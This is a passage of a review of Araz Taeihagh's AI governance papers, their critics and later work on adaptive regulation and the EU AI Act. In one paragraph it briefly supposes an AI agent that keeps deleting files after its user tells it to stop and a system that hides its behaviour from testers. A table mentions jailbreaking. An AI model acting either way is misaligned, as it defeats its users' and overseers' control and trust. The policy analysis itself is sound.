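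Inga Ulnicane, who led the 2021 paper on policy documents, makes a related criticism in *Governance fix?* (2024). She adapts the idea of a "technological fix", a quick technical solution to a complicated social problem. A governance fix is a set of rules that experts can draw up quickly without asking the public what the technology is for. She finds this approach in early international work on generative AI, which concentrated on risks and gave the public little say in the technology's direction.

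Neither scholar mentions Taeihagh in her abstract. Ulnicane also does not mention him in her own account of her article, *Governance fix for generative AI?*, where she lists the G7, the OECD and the AI Safety Summit as the initiatives she studied. The critiques are therefore objections to a wider approach rather than replies to his article.

Criticisms that "Governance of artificial intelligence" treats governance as a neutral technical exercise apply only in part. Taeihagh says that framing helps decide which problems governments address, and that the public should debate it. He warns that an elite few could build their interests into AI, and that companies could use the obscurity of algorithms to justify their own involvement in regulation. He also calls for research into whose values AI policies promote.

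Paul's objection is stronger against the article's starting point. Taeihagh presents risk management as the way to obtain AI's benefits, and lists those benefits without asking how often they appear in practice. He reports ethical objections to autonomous weapons but pays little attention to whether a government should sometimes decline to use AI at all. Even when he discusses framing, one of his aims is to avoid amplifying public fears, which assumes that the fears are probably exaggerated.

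Taeihagh and Ulnicane disagree most clearly about the role of the state. Taeihagh describes adaptive and hybrid governance as involving a "diminished role of the government" in controlling society's resources. Ulnicane thinks governments have a special duty to correct the imbalance of power in AI, because a few large companies hold so much of it, and that they should do so by involving the public. Taeihagh's own evidence on lobbying and capture supports her position better than it supports a smaller role for the state.

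### "Governance of Generative AI"

Taeihagh returned to the subject with a second special issue of *Policy and Society*. In its introduction, *Governance of Generative AI*, Taeihagh (2025) presents the issue as building on the one from 2021. In September 2025, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG) summarised the introduction for public managers in *A framework for governance of Generative AI*. The summary brought Taeihagh's work to these managers, but it does not show that any of them changed a policy because of it.

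| Subject | 2021 introduction | 2025 introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Systems fail in situations missing from their training | Systems also invent false information |
| Intellectual property | Companies use it to keep algorithms secret | Companies train models on other people's work without permission |
| Misuse | Mainly the misuse of personal data | Also fraud, misinformation and "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards |
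| Jobs | Routine middle-skill work is most at risk | Automation also affects the creative industries |
| Approach | Adaptive and hybrid governance | Adaptive, participatory and proactive governance |

The entry on jobs reflects a real change. In 2021 Taeihagh reported that work requiring creative intelligence was relatively safe from automation, but generative AI soon cast doubt on this. Much of the rest is unchanged. Opacity, data governance and the power of large companies remain central, and regulatory sandboxes are still recommended. The 2025 article also repeats the complaint that technology companies pass their risks on to society and governments.

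The new emphasis on participation brings Taeihagh closer to his critics. Ulnicane's article on the governance fix appeared in print in the 2025 issue. In his abstract, Taeihagh lists the shortcomings of technocratic governance among the issue's themes and no longer mentions hybrid governance.

The second introduction drops the focus on narrow AI but gives little space to the dangers of highly capable general systems. The nearest category is "control risks", which ANZSOG explains as the difficulty of regaining control of a system during a malfunction. This covers an AI agent that keeps deleting files after its user tells it to stop, but not obviously a system that hides its behaviour from its testers or one that helps someone make a biological weapon. Neither of these last two dangers appears in Taeihagh's abstract or in ANZSOG's summary, which mentions national security only in connection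 with fraud, cybercrime and fake media.

The issue includes work from AI safety research. In *When code isn't law*, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) argue that regulators cannot directly check a deep learning system against a set of rules, because its behaviour emerges from training rather than line-by-line design. They propose adapting the expert-agency model, which has worked in aviation and nuclear power.

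Their argument also limits where the law can be enforced through a system's code, an option Taeihagh discussed in 2021. One of his examples was a robot whose camera automatically blurs faces. A programmer can add that step, but cannot stop a language model from giving dangerous advice by finding and deleting the line of code responsible.

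## How the 2021 paper on regulating disruptive technologies was used

The third work is the broadest, covering any emerging technology that could change economic and social life. In their abstract, Taeihagh, Ramesh and Howlett say they want to develop "generalizable propositions" about how governments should respond to such technologies.

### The argument and the policy brief

According to the Lee Kuan Yew School's policy brief on the paper, technologies such as AI and blockchain (a digital ledger that many computers share) are so complex and change so quickly that officials and the public struggle to get accurate facts about them. Governments also face the pacing problem, uncertainty about policy, and unequal power, which affects who gets the benefits.

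The main advice is to combine two kinds of policy tool. Substantive tools, such as licences and standards, directly control what people may make, sell or do. Procedural tools, such as consulting the affected groups, change how a government reaches its decisions. The brief recommends substantive tools for known risks and procedural tools for emerging ones. For example, a government regulating delivery drones could set a weight limit because it knows that heavy falling objects hurt people. It may not yet know what else residents will object to, so it could meet them regularly and write further rules later.

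The brief calls this combination "hybrid", but it differs from hybrid governance, in which the state shares regulation with private bodies. A government could use both kinds of tool and still do all the regulating itself.

The other five recommendations are to involve developers, industry and the public, to work with other countries on problems such as data privacy, to make regulation proactive, to balance innovation with protection, and to adjust rules in real time. For the last, the brief suggests "asynchronous regulatory tools" but does not explain the phrase.

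The advice sounds more settled in the brief than in the abstract, which describes general principles as something to look for. The brief also treats AI and blockchain alike, although the special issue also set out to study specific technologies. The differences matter because a government can license the company that runs a chatbot, but a public blockchain may have no operator to license.

Unequal power is part of the problem the brief describes, but none of its six recommendations would limit a company's influence, and the one on participation names technology developers first. Two of the others are hard to combine, because rules that many countries have agreed on are slow to change.

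### Use by scholars and official bodies

Nah and colleagues use the paper in discussing information asymmetry, but there are few other clear cases of substantive use. Research on how governments manage data lists it as a reference, along with the AV article and the 2018 ridesharing study.

Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, cover much of the same ground as the paper on regulating disruptive technologies but do not cite it. They instead cite Taeihagh's "Governance of artificial intelligence" five times, a natural choice for an editorial about AI. Four of these citations are alongside other works, and the fifth is for the widening gap between technology and regulation. They also recommend models that combine self-regulation with state oversight, much as Taeihagh does, but do not credit him.

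There is even less sign that official bodies have used the paper. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, gives a similar diagnosis in *Regulating for the future*, a chapter of its 2025 regulatory outlook. The chapter describes how information asymmetries and uncertainty about a technology's path make it hard for officials to decide what to regulate. None of its 87 references is to Taeihagh's work. More than a third are to the OECD's own publications, which left less room for academics, though the chapter does cite some, including David Guston on anticipatory governance.

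These ideas were common before 2021, so the similarity is not evidence of influence. The World Economic Forum's *Emerging Technologies* (2019) had already described the pacing problem, drawing on a study for the consulting firm Deloitte. Currie and colleagues also cite a 2011 chapter by the legal scholar Gary Marchant on the growing gap between technology and the law. An official who worries that law is falling behind technology could have got the idea from any of these.

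### The 2023 special issue

Taeihagh edited another special issue two years later, for the *Journal of Economic Policy Reform*. In its introduction, *Addressing Policy Challenges of Disruptive Technologies* (2023), he cites the 2021 paper on information asymmetries, policy uncertainty and power dynamics. He adds that many of the people governments consult lack the expertise to understand the technology, and that dominant companies can gain influence over the bodies that set standards. Both points weaken the brief's case for participation, because the best-informed participants may also have the most to gain.

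The issue's four articles offer some evidence on whether general principles are possible. Weiss and Biermann compared how France and the UK protect critical infrastructure, such as energy and banking, from cyberattacks. The French agency has 600 staff and a budget of over €100 million, and can compel companies to strengthen their security. The UK relies more on guidance and financial incentives. Weiss and Biermann attribute the difference partly to each country's history of state involvement in the economy. If they are right, the same advice will produce different rules in different countries.

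They also propose a more general rule that governments tend to use central authority against specific attackers and coordination against weaknesses spread across a system. This is close to the kind of proposition that Taeihagh, Ramesh and Howlett wanted, although it is based on two countries and describes what governments do, which may not be what works best.

Porter and Tan argue for adaptive responses to cyber threats, using Estonia as their example. After a large attack in 2007, Estonia set up a volunteer cyber unit and expanded information sharing between government and companies. But Taeihagh's summary shows that Estonia took some of the measures before the attack, creating its emergency response team and signing an agreement with companies in critical sectors in 2006. The case shows that Estonia prepared well, but not that an adaptive design worked better than a conventional one would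 have.

Wong and Hinnant classify government uses of big data by whether regulation favours the state or private parties, and by whether the two share information. They describe China's social credit system as state-centred with little sharing, and the EU's data protection law as private-centred with more sharing. They present the classification as a source of hypotheses for others to test.

The fourth article, by Pande and Taeihagh, is the most useful for judging the 2021 advice. It examines Singapore's rules for AVs, drones, industrial robots and care robots. Singapore requires human supervision and a way to stop the machine, and regularly reviews its rules. Pande and Taeihagh conclude that this control-oriented strategy limited the risks while allowing experiments. They want clearer rules on liability, more frequent revision, and sunset clauses, which make a rule expire on a set date unless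 the government renews it.

### Large technology companies

Taeihagh has since paid more attention to power. In "The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs" (2026), Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh use the multiple streams framework, a theory in which policy changes when a problem, a workable solution and favourable politics come together. Policy entrepreneurs are the people or organisations that help bring these together, as a drug company might for a law on drug prices. According to an August 2026 NUS article, Khanal and colleagues call the largest technology companies "super" policy entrepreneurs because companies such as Microsoft and Alibaba do this across many industries and countries, and at every stage of policymaking.

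Taeihagh told NUS that earlier companies had done some of these things, but not to this degree. This is harder to show than a difference in kind, because it requires a measure of influence that works for both an oil company and a search engine.

The researchers had expected more conflict between governments and these companies, but found what Taeihagh calls "symbiosis", as officials adopt generative AI for their own work. This adds a problem that the 2021 brief does not mention. A government that runs its services on a company's AI may hesitate to impose a rule on that company if it could interrupt those services.

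Taeihagh's international proposals have also become narrower. The brief recommended globally consistent frameworks, but he now argues for a "minimum viable agreement" between the major powers on the most dangerous uses of AI, because the race between the US and China makes each less willing to regulate its own companies. He wants other countries to negotiate in regional blocs, since a single developing country has little bargaining power against a company whose services it needs.

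### Newer accounts of adaptive and risk-based regulation

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a George Washington University paper, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies. Two of its reasons, scarce information and constant change, are also in the 2021 brief. The 2026 paper's introduction cites Marchant for the observation that law lags behind technology.

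The George Washington paper raises two problems missing from the brief. The first is tail risk, the chance of an unlikely but extreme outcome. Adaptive regulation relies on learning from experience, which suits a technology whose failures are small and frequent. It works much less well when the first serious failure could be a catastrophe, because the lesson would come too late. The paper therefore recommends identifying extreme outcomes early and using scenarios to plan for them. For advanced AI, tail risk is probably the most important omission from the 2021 advice.

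The second problem is that people react to rules, for instance by evading them. If a government restricted AI models above a certain size, a developer might connect several smaller ones. The paper proposes preparing to live with some harms as well as trying to prevent them.

Currie and colleagues focus on AI. They reject Judge Frank Easterbrook's 1996 argument that the internet needed no special law beyond general legal principles. They classify AI's risks as functional (such as biased algorithms), structural (such as job losses), or relational (which come from unequal power and knowledge).

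The relational risks resemble the information asymmetry and power dynamics described in the 2021 paper, but Currie and colleagues offer a more specific remedy, "transparency escrows" that would let regulators review a company's confidential data. To reconcile international consistency with quick adjustment, they propose that countries agree on core matters, such as how to classify risks, and that each country decide how to apply them.

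### The EU's AI Act compared with the advice

The EU's AI Act, which covers both specific uses of AI and general-purpose models, shows how far the brief's advice resembles current law.

| Advice in the brief | Feature of the AI Act | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Use licences and standards for known risks | High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, need an assessment before sale | Close |
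| Involve the affected groups | A board brings together several groups, and the public can comment on codes of conduct | Close |
| Balance innovation and protection | Spam filters and other minimal-risk systems face no new duties | Close |
| Let rules evolve | Providers monitor products after sale, and the European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list | Partial |
| Make rules consistent across countries | The US, UK and China regulate AI differently | Poor |

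The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets large fines for breaking its rules. The brief doesn't discuss when a government should ban a use or how severely it should punish a company. It also gives no test for the right balance between innovation and protection, which is the main point in dispute. Currie and colleagues report that 44 European chief executives asked the EU in June 2025 to pause the Act because of its costs and its effect on innovation.

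These matches are not evidence that the paper influenced the Act. The Commission had already proposed risk-based rules in a white paper in February 2020. The brief's advice is also so general that most modern technology laws would match some of it.

Currie and colleagues use the EU's AI Act as an example of regulation that came only after a technology had arrived, and write that generative AI spurred it. But the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so generative AI changed the Act's contents but did not prompt it.

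### Whether adaptive rules cause delay

A promise to revise rules later can become an excuse for not setting binding limits now. An article in the JOLT Digest, an online publication of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, warns that if lawmakers wait too long, a technology may already be harming society and may have created billionaires ready to capture the rulemaking. Reuel and Undheim, who support adaptive governance, list insufficient oversight among its risks.

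Weak early rules may also last longer than intended. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) explains that agreement on a rule is often so hard to reach that institutions prefer to leave it unchanged, even when new evidence suggests revising it. The OECD reports that its members still lag in evaluating regulations after they take effect. A government could therefore adopt a voluntary code as a first step and never follow it with stronger rules.

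Adaptive rules may favour large companies too. Each revision means another consultation, and start-ups and charities, unlike companies with policy departments, cannot attend them all. Regulators may also be short of staff. In an OECD survey of 57 regulators, more than half had difficulty hiring well-qualified staff, especially in digital fields.

Rigid rules can also put small firms at a disadvantage. The Digital Regulation Platform's *Transformative technologies (AI) challenges and principles of regulation* warns that a complex web of regulations could leave only large firms able to afford compliance, and therefore recommends flexible rules. Flexibility helps small firms if it reduces the number of requirements, but not if the requirements change every year.

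The main reply to the charge of delay is that a rule can be both adaptive and binding. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a regulator overseeing a developer that does not bear all the harm it may cause. Society learns about the technology by scaling it up and by waiting, and the regulator adjusts the cap as information arrives. The limit would change over time but would always bind the developer.

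The JOLT Digest article proposes something similar for legislation. Lawmakers would pass laws now, and different provisions would take effect automatically depending on what AI turns out to do. Lawmakers would then not need a new political agreement at each stage, which is where revision is likely to fail according to The Regulatory Review.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock apply the pacing problem to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They argue that anyone who thinks such AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep governments' options open. Keeping options open is different from waiting, because a government that does nothing may lose some of its options.

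Singapore's robot rules and Reuel and Undheim's proposal for minimum safety standards also fit this reply, since both start with binding requirements and then revise them. The 2021 brief allows for such rules but does not require them, so a government could follow all six recommendations without setting any firm limits. Automatic triggers would help only if the regulator could trust the information behind them. For example, if a cap on driverless taxis tightens when accidents rise, the company reporting them has a reason to report fewer.
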